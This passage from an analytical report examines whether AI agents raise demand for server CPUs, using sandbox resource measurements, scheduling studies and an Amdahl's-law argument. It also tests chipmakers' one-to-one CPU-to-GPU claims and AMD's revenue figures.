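*TAO* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler that takes an agent off the GPU while its tool runs and tries to predict when the tool will finish. With 64 agents working on coding tasks and eight H100 GPUs, the average task took 185 seconds, compared with 253 for the best existing scheduler. The GPUs also produced about 30% more text, without faster tools. The gains were smaller in the other settings, and in a few an existing scheduler did slightly better.

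Memory limits how far an operator can take this. A waiting agent's cached results take up space on the GPU, and a crowded server has to discard some of them. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, the server could reuse 99% of the agents' earlier input with 15 agents running at once, but only 17% with 20. The model's writing speed for each agent fell by almost half. Faster tools can help a GPU indirectly by shortening the time it has to hold an idle agent's data.

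### Where tools run

A coding agent such as Claude Code normally runs its commands on the machine where the developer started it, which may be a laptop. The model runs in a data center, but the compiling and testing use a processor the developer already owns. Much of the tool time in Zhu and colleagues' logs may have been spent on developers' own machines. That work could increase demand for better laptops, but it doesn't increase the number of server CPUs the AI company needs.

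Other calls go to an outside service, such as a search engine or Wolfram Alpha. The agent's operator waits for the result, while the service's owner supplies the computing power. Tools add directly to the operator's CPU demand only when they run in its data center, for example in sandboxes it rents out with the model.

The outside services still matter to AMD because their owners also buy server CPUs. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* says that the databases, web services and caches behind agents depend on CPUs and grow with the number of agents. ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, likewise attributes the demand both to running agents and to the extra load they put on existing applications. This is a sensible argument for higher CPU sales across the economy, but a poor one for a particular ratio of CPUs to GPUs in a GPU operator's data center, since the extra CPUs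 may be in other data centers.

The load on outside services can be substantial without leading to a hardware purchase. A reader who manages computer systems for other companies commented on ServeTheHome's article that one agent server caused 18% of the load on a customer's inventory systems, which were still running on an older generation of AMD chips. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Papermaster's remark that companies have machines with spare capacity.

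Service owners can also avoid repeating work by storing answers for reuse. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 search queries from an AI search product and found that about two thirds of the calls were repeated queries. Storing the answers cut total search time by 19% in their test.

### When the GPU gets faster

Suppose a task takes 60 seconds of model time and 40 seconds of tool time, with no overlap. Tools take 40% of the total. If the operator then installs GPUs that run the model three times as fast, the model needs 20 seconds and the tools still need 40. The task now takes 60 seconds, and the tools' share has risen to 67%.

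In general, if the model takes M seconds, the tools take T seconds, and the new GPU is s times as fast, then

tools' share = T ÷ (M/s + T).

As s increases, the share approaches 100%, but the task can never take less than T seconds. In this example, even an infinitely fast GPU would make the task only 2.5 times as fast, because the 40 seconds of tool calls would remain. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole job can gain from speeding up one part of it. Eibschitz Segal also invokes this law.

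The tools' share of the time rose by more than half in this example, but each task still requires the same amount of CPU work. If the company runs the same number of tasks each day, it needs the same total CPU capacity. Because the GPUs are faster, it could even buy fewer of them, which would raise the ratio of CPUs to GPUs without increasing CPU sales.

The result differs if the operator keeps the same number of GPUs and has enough work to fill them. Suppose each GPU serves 20 agents at a time, and agents give up their places to others during tool calls. The average number of agents running tools for each GPU is then 20 × 40/60, or about 13. With the faster GPU it is 20 × 40/20, or 40. The CPU work per GPU triples, as AMD's white paper predicts.

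To turn those agents into cores, one needs Hong's ratio. Let c be the average number of the operator's cores that an agent keeps busy during its tool time, and b the number of agents that the GPU serves at once. The cores needed for each GPU are then

b × c × T ÷ (M/s).

If the tools are compilers and tests that each keep one core busy, the faster GPU needs 40 cores, up from about 13 for the old one. If they are mostly web requests that use a twentieth of a core, it needs two cores, up from less than one. If they run on users' laptops, c is zero and the operator needs no extra cores for tools. The tools' share of the time is 67% in all three cases.

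## How much CPU capacity agent sandboxes use

A coding agent in a sandbox keeps roughly a tenth of one CPU core busy on average. It may need one or two cores for a few seconds when it runs tests, then almost nothing while the model writes its next request. One CPU therefore has enough cores for many agents, though memory often runs out first. The number of new CPUs needed for agents depends heavily on how operators handle these bursts and pauses.

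### What a sandbox holds

A separate sandbox limits the damage from a bad command and keeps each agent away from other customers' data. Agents also need different software for different tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, each task had its own container image, a package of the programs and files needed to start the sandbox, and the images averaged 3.5 GB. An agent also builds on its earlier work, so a library it installs in one tool call must still be there for the next.

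While the model generates, the sandbox usually stays in place with little to compute. A core can switch to another agent's work in a fraction of a second, and the idle agent loses nothing. Memory is harder to reassign because the operator must first copy its contents elsewhere. In Hong's tests, memory use often stayed high while the agent waited for the model, even though the CPU was almost idle.

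A sandbox that reaches its CPU limit just runs more slowly, but if it reaches a hard memory limit, the operating system may kill one of its programs. If that program is the harness, the agent can lose its whole conversation and have to start again.

### A tenth of a core

The most detailed figures come from *AgentCgroup*, published in February 2026. The researchers ran Claude Code on software-repair tasks, 111 times with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU and 33 times with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. Their machine had a 24-core Intel desktop chip and 128 GB of memory. They set no resource limits on the sandboxes and recorded CPU and memory use every second.

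Agents used 13.2% of one core on average with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. They rarely used more than half a core (8.2% of samples with Haiku and 0.5% with GLM), although the highest peaks exceeded 1.75 cores.

Memory use was just as uneven. The agent software needed about 185 MB throughout. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the heaviest tasks reached 4 GB. These bursts typically lasted one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

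From these figures, the researchers calculated that a machine with 128 GB of memory could hold 32 to 64 agents if an operator reserved 2 to 4 GB for each. Sixty-four agents, each using 13.2% of a core, would keep about 8.4 of the 24 cores busy, so CPU use would be below 36% when the memory ran out. This is an estimate for an operator who reserves memory cautiously, because the researchers didn't run 64 agents at once.

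The estimate assumes that operators reserve enough memory for each agent's peak use, which agents reach less than 2% of the time. At their average use of 264 MB each, nearly 500 agents would fit in 128 GB, but the cores would run out at about 180 agents with Haiku or 315 with GLM. No operator could pack a machine that tightly, but one who shared memory well instead of reserving it for the peak could run out of CPU capacity first.

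The balance also depends on the machine. For a test in June 2026, AMD fitted a server with two of its new 256-core chips and 4 TB of memory, or 2 TB per chip. If each agent reserved the same 2 to 4 GB, each chip could serve 500 to 1,000 agents, which would use 26% to 53% of its cores. Server cores are usually slower than desktop cores, so the true share would be somewhat higher.

### Bursts

Hong found that most tool calls keep at least one core busy, which may seem to contradict these low averages. The median call used between 0.68 of a core in CrewAI and 1.41 cores in CAMEL.

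Both results can be true, because an agent that runs tools for a tenth of the time and uses 1.3 cores while doing so averages 0.13 cores. Hong's agents probably used more CPU than *AgentCgroup*'s, though. Tools took between 22% and 43% of their time, which at one core per call would mean an average of 0.2 to 0.4 cores. This estimate is rough because the median call is short and the long calls may use the CPU differently.

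Evidence from a commercial service supports the same conclusion. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found spiky CPU and memory use in records from 100 sandboxes on a platform of the Chinese company Ant Group, covering an eight-hour working day. The records contain one sample a minute, which is too coarse to show a burst of a second or two. The researchers also rescaled the records to protect the platform's data, so readers can't tell how many cores the agents used.

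The researchers therefore ran two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and sampled their CPU and memory use every second. The CPU was idle more than 80% of the time, and memory more than 50%. During tool calls, each was idle less than 20% of the time. Two of the researchers work at AMD, and others at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Ant Group. AMD's involvement is little reason to doubt the finding, because evidence that agents leave CPUs idle most of the time hardly helps AMD sell more of them.

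All three studies found low average CPU use and high peaks. But they mostly cover coding and command-line work, so the averages may not hold for agents that search large document collections or mainly fetch web pages.

### Fitting more agents on a machine

The easiest way to use idle cores is to let agents share them. Suppose each of n agents needs one full core for a fraction p = 13% of the time, at random times independent of the other agents. The average number of busy cores is then np, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical swing around that average, is √(np(1 − p)).

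Together, 64 agents use 8.3 cores on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. About 17 cores, three standard deviations above the average, would therefore nearly always be enough, compared with 64 if each agent had its own. For 640 agents, the same allowance gives 109 cores, which is only 1.3 times their average use, compared with twice the average for 64 agents. Sharing therefore works better on big machines, which is an argument for chips with many cores.

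Sharing memory takes more care. *AgentCgroup* describes a prototype that slows or freezes less important agents when memory runs short, instead of killing them. It was tested by replaying the memory use of three agents that needed 1,233 MB in total, with a limit of 1,100 MB. Without the prototype, the operating system killed one of the agents. With it, all three finished, and the most important one took 2.8% longer.

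Hong tried a similar approach with pairs of agents and 10% less memory than their combined peak. When each agent had a fixed budget, at least two of every three attempts failed. Every attempt succeeded with Hong's controller, which moves memory from agents waiting for a model to agents whose tools are running. Both experiments involved only two or three agents and a modest shortage. They show that an operator can reserve somewhat less than the combined peak, but not that hundreds of agents can safely share a machine if the operator plans only for their average use.

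Operators can't easily predict the peaks either. In *AgentCgroup*, three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. In Hong's smaller set of tasks, the framework explained 53% of the variation in peak memory and the task only 4%. An operator that runs one framework on familiar work could perhaps set reasonable resource limits, but a cloud company that accepts any customer's agent has much less information for setting them.

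A more drastic method is to pause the sandbox whenever the model is generating. The operator saves a snapshot of the sandbox's memory and files, lets someone else use the hardware, and restores the snapshot for the next tool call. Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs and Google's Agent Sandbox both offer this.

Park and colleagues estimated the cost of shutting the sandbox down after every tool call by applying Amazon's published prices to the calls they had recorded. Doing so would cut the charge for CPU and memory by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring the sandbox would raise the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

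These figures imply that the snapshots alone cost about 4.5 times as much as the always-on sandbox and roughly seven times what the pauses saved. Pausing would break even only if the average wait were about seven times as long. Pausing after every call therefore makes little sense at these prices, but it could still save money when a developer goes to lunch or leaves a session open overnight. Keeping the sandbox on for a while after each call avoids some snapshots but increases idle time.

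The estimate covers what a customer would be billed for a snapshot, not the physical work of taking one. That bill could fall if Amazon cut its prices or engineers found a way to save only what has changed. Starting a fresh sandbox each time is no better, because the agent's files and running programs would be lost. It is also slow. In *AgentCgroup*, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time for a task.

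Customers who pay for each second of use, rather than by the month, save money by releasing a machine they don't need, even for twenty seconds. The cloud provider can then sell the idle capacity to another customer. Park and colleagues argue that both sides would benefit, but that today's snapshot methods and prices are obstacles.

### Whether better packing could replace new servers

If CPUs are idle for most of the time an agent runs, operators could meet much of the new demand by running more agents on each machine. The cautious limit on *AgentCgroup*'s 24-core machine was 32 to 64 agents. If the operator solved the memory problem, the same machine could serve about 127 agents with Haiku at 70% CPU use, so the same number of agents would need a quarter to a half as many machines.

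Papermaster said in *AI Compute* that agents will put half-idle racks to better use, but this holds only if operators pack agents well onto machines. A company that reserves enough CPU capacity for each agent's peak use will end up with more machines running at a fraction of capacity. The parallel workflows he described help, because one agent can use a core while another waits for its model to respond.

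One good reply to the objection is that the calculation for shared cores assumed that agents work independently, and often they don't. Ten sub-agents that start together may all run the tests at once, and a company's agents will tend to be busiest when its employees are. The operator then needs spare cores or has to let some work wait.

Even a single agent can overload a machine if it launches every tool call that is ready to run. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 300 test workflows built from a catalog of about 1,200 tools. Better timing avoids some of these overloads while keeping the steps in the required order. Models scheduled the calls more safely when they had information about each tool's resource needs, although the improvement varied from model to model. Operators can therefore reduce some of the need for headroom by using software to schedule calls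 better.

Agents' need for memory could also help AMD sell more CPUs, even while existing ones are mostly idle. Chen and colleagues labeled 632 of their tools as heavy on memory and only 201 as heavy on CPU, though a tool could have both labels. An operator whose servers have no room for more memory modules has to buy another server, which comes with a CPU. But this has little to do with Papermaster's reasoning, which was about work for CPUs, and operators could instead order servers with more memory per core.

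Growth in the number of agents is probably the best reply to the argument that packing more sandboxes onto each machine will limit demand for CPUs. Packing saves a limited amount, and once a machine is full, further growth requires another one. AMD's launch slides from July 2026 put growth in tokens processed per month at 158-fold over two years. If the number of sandboxes grew at that rate, it would cancel out a threefold gain from packing in about five months. Sandboxes are surely growing more slowly, since longer contexts add tokens without adding agents, and many agents run on laptops. Still, if the number of agents keeps doubling, a threefold gain would only delay purchases.

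### Chips sold by agents per watt

AMD's July slides put host nodes and sandbox servers in separate categories because they are designed differently. Host nodes have fast cores and quick connections to the GPUs, while sandbox servers have as many cores per watt as possible. According to the trade site Converge Digest, AMD presented a 96-core chip for host nodes and a 256-core chip for sandboxes.

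Using many low-power cores fits the measurements fairly well, because most calls need only one or two cores and a large pool can handle bursts of demand from many agents. Low power use matters because the available power limits how many servers a data center can run.

AMD says its sandbox chip supports up to 2.1 times as many agents per watt as Intel's best, and up to 2.8 times as many as Arm-based chips. According to an endnote, AMD estimated these figures from the number of threads (separate streams of instructions) each chip can run at once, not by running agents. Each AMD core runs two threads, which share the core's circuits. The sandbox chip has 512 threads and a default power of 400 watts, or 1.28 threads per watt. Arm's AGI CPU has 136 threads at 300 watts, or 0.45 threads per watt, which gives the ratio of 2.8.

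AMD's chip runs two threads per core and Arm's runs one, so counting cores instead of threads would cut AMD's advantage from 2.8 times to 1.4 times. Two threads sharing a core can do more work than one, but rarely twice as much, so the difference for agents is probably between those two figures, ignoring differences in core speed.

The larger problem is that the estimate leaves out memory. AMD acknowledges in an endnote that the real number of agents will vary with memory, software and the type of work. In *AgentCgroup*'s calculation, the server runs out of memory while most of its cores are idle. Extra threads would not let a server like that run any more agents. The power figures also cover only the CPU, so they leave out the electricity that memory uses.

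AMD plans to release a chip designed specifically for sandboxes in 2028. According to its slides, AMD will optimize the chip for performance per "system watt", which should be a better guide for buyers because it covers more than the CPU. *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, October 2026) describes Helion, a planned AMD rack for agents with up to 32,768 CPU cores and only 16 GPUs. AMD gave no power or cooling figures for Helion in its presentation, so buyers can't yet work out how many agents it would support per watt.

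## What the one-to-one ratio of CPUs to GPUs means

The one-to-one ratio comes mainly from chipmakers, who base it on talks with customers and their own forecasts. None of them has published a count of installed chips to support it. The usual comparison with the old 1:8 ratio is also uneven, because the old ratio counts the CPUs inside GPU servers, while the new one includes CPUs in separate racks. Both ratios also count each CPU as one chip, whether it has 88 cores or 256.

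### Who gives the ratio, and on what basis

McNamara's May post for AMD cites no customer, site or measurement for the ratio, and neither did Papermaster in *AI Compute*.

Lisa Su was more careful on AMD's first-quarter earnings call, saying that the ratio is "very hard to call exactly" but is getting closer to 1:1, and that with enough agents there could be more CPUs than GPUs (AMD, 2026). When an analyst asked how AMD's forecast for the CPU market had doubled within months, Su replied that AMD had collected long-term forecasts from customers and analyzed their workloads. That is evidence of what customers plan, but AMD has published neither the forecasts nor the analysis. Su also said supply was tight, and customers who fear a shortage have a reason to overstate their needs.

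Intel had made the same argument on 23 April. In Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), Tan says customers are installing CPUs alongside accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) "in a ratio that is moving back towards the CPU". He gives no figures there and cites customers and demand for Intel's products as evidence.

Zinsner and Tan gave the figures in response to analysts' questions. Wccftech's *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever* quotes Zinsner as saying that training uses seven or eight GPUs per CPU, and inference (running a finished model) probably three or four. With agents, he said, the ratio becomes one to one and could "even flip in the other direction a little bit". Fortune (2026) reports the same figures. According to MarketBeat, Tan described the CPU-to-GPU ratio moving from 1:8 toward 1:4, and potentially to parity or better. Both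 presented parity as something agents might bring about, and neither gave an example of a site that had reached it.

Red Hat says the same call included reports of customers with four CPUs for every GPU. Neither the prepared remarks nor Zinsner's quoted answer supports this, and a ratio of four to one would be far more than "a little bit".

Futurum's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* describes a demonstration in which an Intel team asked two systems to write the same short Python function. The ratio was nearly seven to one in favor of the GPU on the ordinary inference system. On the agent system, which also fetched web pages, compiled the code and tested it, the ratio was near parity with a tilt toward the CPU. These ratios presumably compare how much of the work or time fell to each processor, and a GPU that serves many users at once would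 change that comparison. They can hardly be counts of chips, since one small request uses only part of each chip.

TrendForce forecasts a CPU-to-GPU ratio between 1:1 and 1:2. It sells market research, not processors, but its forecast may not be independent support, because the article first presents an estimate from Arm and findings by Raj and colleagues, two of whom had ties to Intel. People who repeat only the 1:1 figure also leave out the other end of TrendForce's range, which would mean half as many CPUs as GPUs.

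### Arm's estimate of cores per gigawatt

Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, presented that estimate in March 2026, when the company launched its own server CPU. He said a one-gigawatt data center has about 30 million CPU cores today and will need 120 million for agents. According to The Stack, he reasoned that agents work faster than people and around the clock, and that CPUs have to pass their requests to the accelerators. This supports expecting more CPU work, but it doesn't explain a factor of four, because busier agents also send more work to the GPUs. Haas told investors that the fourfold figure might be too low, according to a transcript from Arm, but the company kept it.

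Arm's press release, which I-Connect007 reprinted, is the most likely source of the "four times more CPUs" that Jalbout mentioned on stage. It says data centers will require "more than 4x the current CPU capacity per GW". But AMD has also published fourfold figures, so the link is unproven.

If the figure is Arm's, Jalbout's version omitted that Arm was counting cores per gigawatt. Even at Arm's investor session, a J.P. Morgan analyst spoke of 120 million CPUs per gigawatt instead of cores, which would be roughly a hundred times too many chips.

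The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* converts the estimate from cores to chips. A gigawatt supports about 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. At around 100 cores per CPU, Arm's starting point of 30 million cores is 300,000 CPUs, which is already close to one CPU for every two accelerators. At 120 cores per CPU, 120 million cores is a million CPUs, or nearly two for each accelerator.

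Arm and AMD agree on the direction of the change but differ on its size. A fourfold increase in CPUs per GPU would move the ratio from 1:8 to 1:2, or from 1:4 to 1:1. Going from 1:8 to 1:1 requires an eightfold increase.

The extra cores also need electricity. The Next Platform calculates that Arm's chip uses 2.2 watts per core. At that rate, 120 million cores would draw about 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of the gigawatt, compared with 66 megawatts for 30 million. At the 3.9 watts per core of Intel's 128-core Xeon, 120 million cores would draw nearly half the gigawatt. Neither figure includes memory.

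A site with a fixed power supply would have to install fewer GPUs to add more CPUs, unless its other equipment became more efficient, so part of the rise in its ratio of CPUs to GPUs could come from buying fewer GPUs. Su told analysts that demand for agent CPUs is "largely additive" to demand for GPUs, but also that CPUs will make up a larger percentage of each gigawatt. Both statements can be true across the industry if it keeps building data centers.

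### One rack and a whole site

AMD's main AI product, the Helios rack, still has the old ratio of one CPU to four GPUs. An AMD brochure lists 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs in the rack, with one CPU and four GPUs in each of its 18 trays. Reaching 1:1 would take another 54 CPUs.

This is consistent with McNamara telling customers to put the extra CPUs in separate racks. An operator that installs 100 Helios racks would have 7,200 GPUs and 1,800 CPUs, so it would need 5,400 more CPUs to have one per GPU. Those would fill about 21 racks at the density of Nvidia's CPU-only rack, which TrendForce says holds 256 chips.

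The separate racks make it harder to compare the new ratio with the old one. On the earnings call, Su divided server CPUs into three groups: general-purpose CPUs, head nodes and CPUs for agents. She said the old ratios of 1:4 and 1:8 referred mainly to head nodes. The 1:1 ratio adds the CPUs for agents, and perhaps some general-purpose ones. Data centers used general-purpose CPUs for databases, storage and websites long before agents, so some of the apparent shift may come from counting existing machines that the old ratio left out.

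Manufacturers choose different head-node ratios for their own reasons. Red Hat lists 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and presents this 1:2 ratio as a response to agents. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a reason that has little to do with running tools, which is that Nvidia designed the earlier Grace CPU so that GPUs could use the CPU's memory to hold more of a model's stored results. Amazon's and AMD's servers have one CPU for four accelerators, and servers with Google's chips have two for eight.

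The number of chips is also a poor measure of their capacity, because CPUs differ in how many cores they have. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* says each Helios CPU has 96 cores, which gives 24 cores per GPU. A technical post from AMD describes the same 18 processors as having "up to 256 cores" each. With 256-core CPUs, the rack would have 64 cores per GPU at the same 1:4 ratio. Nvidia's rack has twice as many CPUs per GPU as Helios, with 88 cores each, or 44 cores per GPU.

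Evidence about whole sites is scarce. Wong and Patel describe Fairwater, a Microsoft data center for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. The power ratio is about 1:6. The Next Platform's rule of thumb implies that 295 megawatts would support roughly 150,000 to 180,000 GPUs. The smaller building could power 120,000 CPUs if each drew 400 watts and no power went to storage, memory or cooling.

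The real number must be well below that, and Wong and Patel put it in the tens of thousands. But the GPU servers also have host CPUs. If there is one for every two GPUs, as in Nvidia's racks, the whole site could come fairly close to 1:1. That ratio would be weak evidence about agents' demand for CPUs, because Wong and Patel say the CPUs in the separate building store and process the data that the GPUs generate.

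### Counting cores instead of chips

An operator who wants to know how many CPUs to buy for agents can start from the number of sessions, meaning agents at work or waiting:

cores per GPU = sessions per GPU × average cores in use per session ÷ target utilization.

Target utilization is the share of CPU cores that the operator wants busy on average. A target of 50% leaves half the cores free for bursts.

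If each GPU supports 100 sessions, each session keeps 0.132 of a core busy, as *AgentCgroup* measured with Claude Haiku, and the target CPU utilization is 50%, then each GPU needs 100 × 0.132 ÷ 0.5, or about 26 cores. A 256-core CPU could therefore run the tools for nearly ten GPUs.

One hundred sessions per GPU is a generous assumption compared with published tests. Li and colleagues ran 64 agents on eight GPUs, and in one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two GPUs ran short of memory at between 15 and 20 agents. At eight sessions per GPU, the tools need about two cores. Newer GPUs have more memory and should support more sessions, and some agents use more CPU. With 100 sessions at 0.4 of a core, the top of the range that Hong's results suggest, the requirement is 80 cores.

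The operator's allocation of cores can matter more than any of this. Suppose the operator reserves 1.5 cores for every session, slightly more than the median tool call used in the most demanding of Hong's frameworks. One hundred sessions then need 150 cores, or 59% of a 256-core CPU. The agents do the same work as before, but the cores are busy less than 9% of the time.

Published sizing advice falls between these two results. Nenni reports "current guidance" of 1 to 1.4 CPUs, or 86 to 120 cores, per GPU. The advice is probably Intel's, since SemiWiki files the article under Intel, but the article names no source. The range implies a CPU with about 86 cores. With a 256-core CPU, the same advice works out to one CPU for every two or three GPUs.

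The advice draws partly on Intel's coding test. More cores per GPU make sense for a large batch of that kind because queued programs can keep the cores busy throughout, which an interactive agent doesn't do. Nenni adds that small, fast models need more CPU capacity for each GPU and that more powerful CPUs lower the ratio.

The table converts the estimates into CPUs of two sizes, Nvidia's 88-core Vera and AMD's largest Venice. The first three rows cover CPUs for agents, while Arm's figures cover a whole data center and use The Next Platform's number of accelerators.

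| Basis | Cores per GPU | 88-core CPUs per GPU | 256-core CPUs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions, average use, 50% target | 26 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Guidance reported by Nenni | 86–120 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| 100 sessions, 1.5 cores reserved for each | 150 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Arm's estimate for today | 50–60 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.2 |
| Arm's estimate with agents | 200–240 | 2.3–2.7 | 0.8–0.9 |

The guidance and the cautious reservation both give at least one CPU per GPU with Nvidia's chip, but even Arm's forecast gives slightly less than one with AMD's largest. AMD's biggest chips therefore make the ratio it predicts harder to reach. An operator that used them could buy a lot of CPU capacity and still be well below 1:1.

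### What one-to-one would require

The CPUs in head nodes count toward the 1:1 ratio. A site with Helios racks already has one CPU for every four GPUs, so it needs three more for every four GPUs. If each added CPU has 256 cores, the site gains 192 cores per GPU. At the average CPU use per session reported in *AgentCgroup*, keeping those cores 50% busy would take about 730 sessions per GPU. If each session reserved 1.5 cores, 128 sessions per GPU would take up all of them.

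A site with Nvidia's racks starts at half a CPU per GPU, so to reach one-to-one it needs half of another 88-core chip, or 44 cores, for each GPU. Filling those cores takes about 170 sessions per GPU at average use, or 29 with the reservation. One-to-one is therefore quite believable for an operator that uses small CPUs and reserves cores generously. With AMD's densest chips, it requires either far more sessions per GPU or much heavier tools.

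In either case, only tools that run in the operator's own data center count toward the total.

Few large sites run only agents. Suppose half of a site's GPUs handle training or ordinary chat and need only one CPU for every four GPUs. For the site to average 1:1, the other half would need 1.75 CPUs each. The chipmakers' forecasts are mostly about agent systems, so a reader who applies them to all data centers will overestimate how many CPUs they need.

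Some training does use CPUs heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score for each attempt. When the task is programming, CPUs have to compile and test every attempt. Wong and Patel report that leading AI companies were running out of CPUs for this in early 2026 and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. They also argue that GPUs' performance per watt is improving much faster than CPUs', so the next generation may need more CPU power relative to GPU power than Fairwater's 1:6. This kind of training may be the strongest argument for a high ratio, because it can keep many cores busy in the operator's own data center. Papermaster didn't mention it in his answer about the ratio.

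No operator appears to have published its own ratio of CPUs to GPUs across a data center. The closest evidence is a deal that OpenAI and Amazon announced in November 2025. According to Red Hat, it gives OpenAI hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs and the ability to expand to "tens of millions of CPUs" for agents. Taken literally, that would be at least ten CPUs for every GPU.

The companies more likely meant Amazon's virtual CPUs in their announcement, since they could hardly have meant chips. Wong and Patel say Intel shipped just over 100 million of its main server CPUs to all its data-center customers in the five years before ChatGPT, or about 20 million a year. At two to a core, 20 million virtual CPUs would be 10 million cores, or about 52,000 chips with 192 cores each. Even with only 200,000 GPUs, that is roughly one CPU chip for every four GPUs.

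## Whether server CPU sales have grown, and why

AMD's server CPU revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Total x86 server CPU shipments rose by only about 20% over the same year, so much of AMD's growth probably came from customers paying more per chip. Lisa Su attributes a significant part of the growth to AI agents but hasn't said how much, and several other causes would produce similar figures.

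### CPUs and GPUs in AMD's results

AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion, and Su named agents among the reasons for rising demand. Second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, up 50% from a year earlier (AMD, 2026). Data-center segment revenue rose 107% to $6.7 billion, but that segment includes both EPYC server CPUs and Instinct GPUs, and the release does not list revenue for each separately.

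Su gave a partial breakdown on her calls with analysts. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* reports that second-quarter server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises each grew by more than 70%, while sales in the data-center AI business, mainly GPUs, more than doubled. GPU sales therefore grew faster than CPU sales. The year-earlier comparison favored GPUs, though, because US export controls had forced AMD to take $800 million in charges on one of its GPUs in the second quarter of 2025 and had probably cut sales too.

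In the third quarter the order reversed, and server CPU sales grew faster than the rest of AMD's data-center segment. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) puts data-center revenue at $8.55 billion, up 97% and equal to 64% of the $13.38 billion total. Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises had each more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). If CPU sales more than doubled while the whole segment grew 97%, the rest must have grown by less than 97%, so the growth in CPU sales is not an effect of counting GPUs in the same segment.

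AMD had only just begun to ship its newest GPUs in volume, and it expects revenue from its data-center AI business to overtake that from server CPUs in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call. This implies that server CPUs still brought in more revenue in the third quarter.

In a November 2025 model, The Next Platform (2025) put AMD's server CPU sales at $9.3 billion, apparently for that year, or about $2.3 billion a quarter. Doubling that quarterly figure gives a rough estimate of $4.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which would leave about $3.9 billion for GPUs and a few smaller products.

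AMD expects even faster growth. In August it forecast that server revenue would grow by more than 70% in 2027. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD earnings* that by November Su was telling analysts "we will about double". According to Eastmoney, she said the forecast had changed because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply.

Intel's data-center business also grew strongly in the third quarter, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, so AMD's gains are not just sales taken from Intel. AMD forecasts $17 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter, against Intel's $15 billion to $16 billion, which would put AMD ahead for the first time. This comparison is more widely reported but less informative about server CPU sales, because the totals cover everything the two companies sell, including AMD's GPUs and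 both companies' PC chips.

### What AMD says about cloud customers

Su's claim about agents was strongest for the cloud. She said in November that providers had added a lot of EPYC capacity for personal and enterprise agents, and that these agents were becoming "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". She also gave two reasons for EPYC purchases that don't require agents: the largest cloud companies had bought the servers to run more of their internal services and to expand what they rent to the public.

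She named Meta's Muse as an example of how quickly personal agents are spreading, with more than 10 million people activating it in its first six weeks. That growth need not take many CPUs. If all 10 million agents ran at once and each used 0.132 of a core, as *AgentCgroup* measured with Claude Haiku, they would use 1.3 million cores. With half the cores left free for bursts, the agents would fit on about 14,000 CPUs of 192 cores each. Reserving 1.5 cores for every agent would raise that to about 78,000 CPUs. For comparison, Intel alone was shipping roughly 20 million server CPUs a year before ChatGPT.

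Those measurements come from coding agents, and personal agents may use more CPU or put more load on other companies' services. But each would have to use many times more CPU for ten million of them to explain a doubling of AMD's sales.

Su also cited OpenAI's choice of Turin, AMD's fifth-generation server CPU, as the head-node CPU for its first custom accelerators. Orders like that grow with the number of accelerators, whether or not the models on them power agents.

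In July, Steve Berg, who runs AMD's server CPU business with cloud companies, called AMD's success in the cloud "a TCO play" (SiliconANGLE, *Agentic AI compute fuels AMD cloud infrastructure gains*, 2026). TCO is total cost of ownership, meaning the purchase price plus power, space and upkeep. He said providers chose AMD because it gave them the right performance per dollar for their workloads. This explains why a buyer would prefer AMD's CPUs, but not why buyers need more CPUs in total.

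The article almost certainly prints "GPU" twice where Berg said "CPU". It quotes him as saying that the GPU "is becoming much more relevant again", and reports that AMD is aiming for nearly 50% of the cloud GPU market by revenue by the end of the year. But GPUs had never stopped being relevant to AI, and Berg's job is selling server CPUs.

Wheatley makes a more basic mistake when he writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, because the agents' models usually run on GPUs.

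### How much comes from revenue per chip

Revenue can grow because a company sells more chips or earns more on each one. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* cites data from Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, showing that unit sales of x86 server CPUs were 20% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Total x86 shipments fell over the same period because of weak demand for PCs.

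The 20% covers AMD and Intel together, and AMD's own shipments may have grown faster. For any assumed growth in units, the increase in revenue per chip follows from

revenue growth factor = unit growth factor × growth factor of revenue per chip.

The table applies this to an exact doubling of revenue. Su said "more than doubled", so the true increases would be slightly larger.

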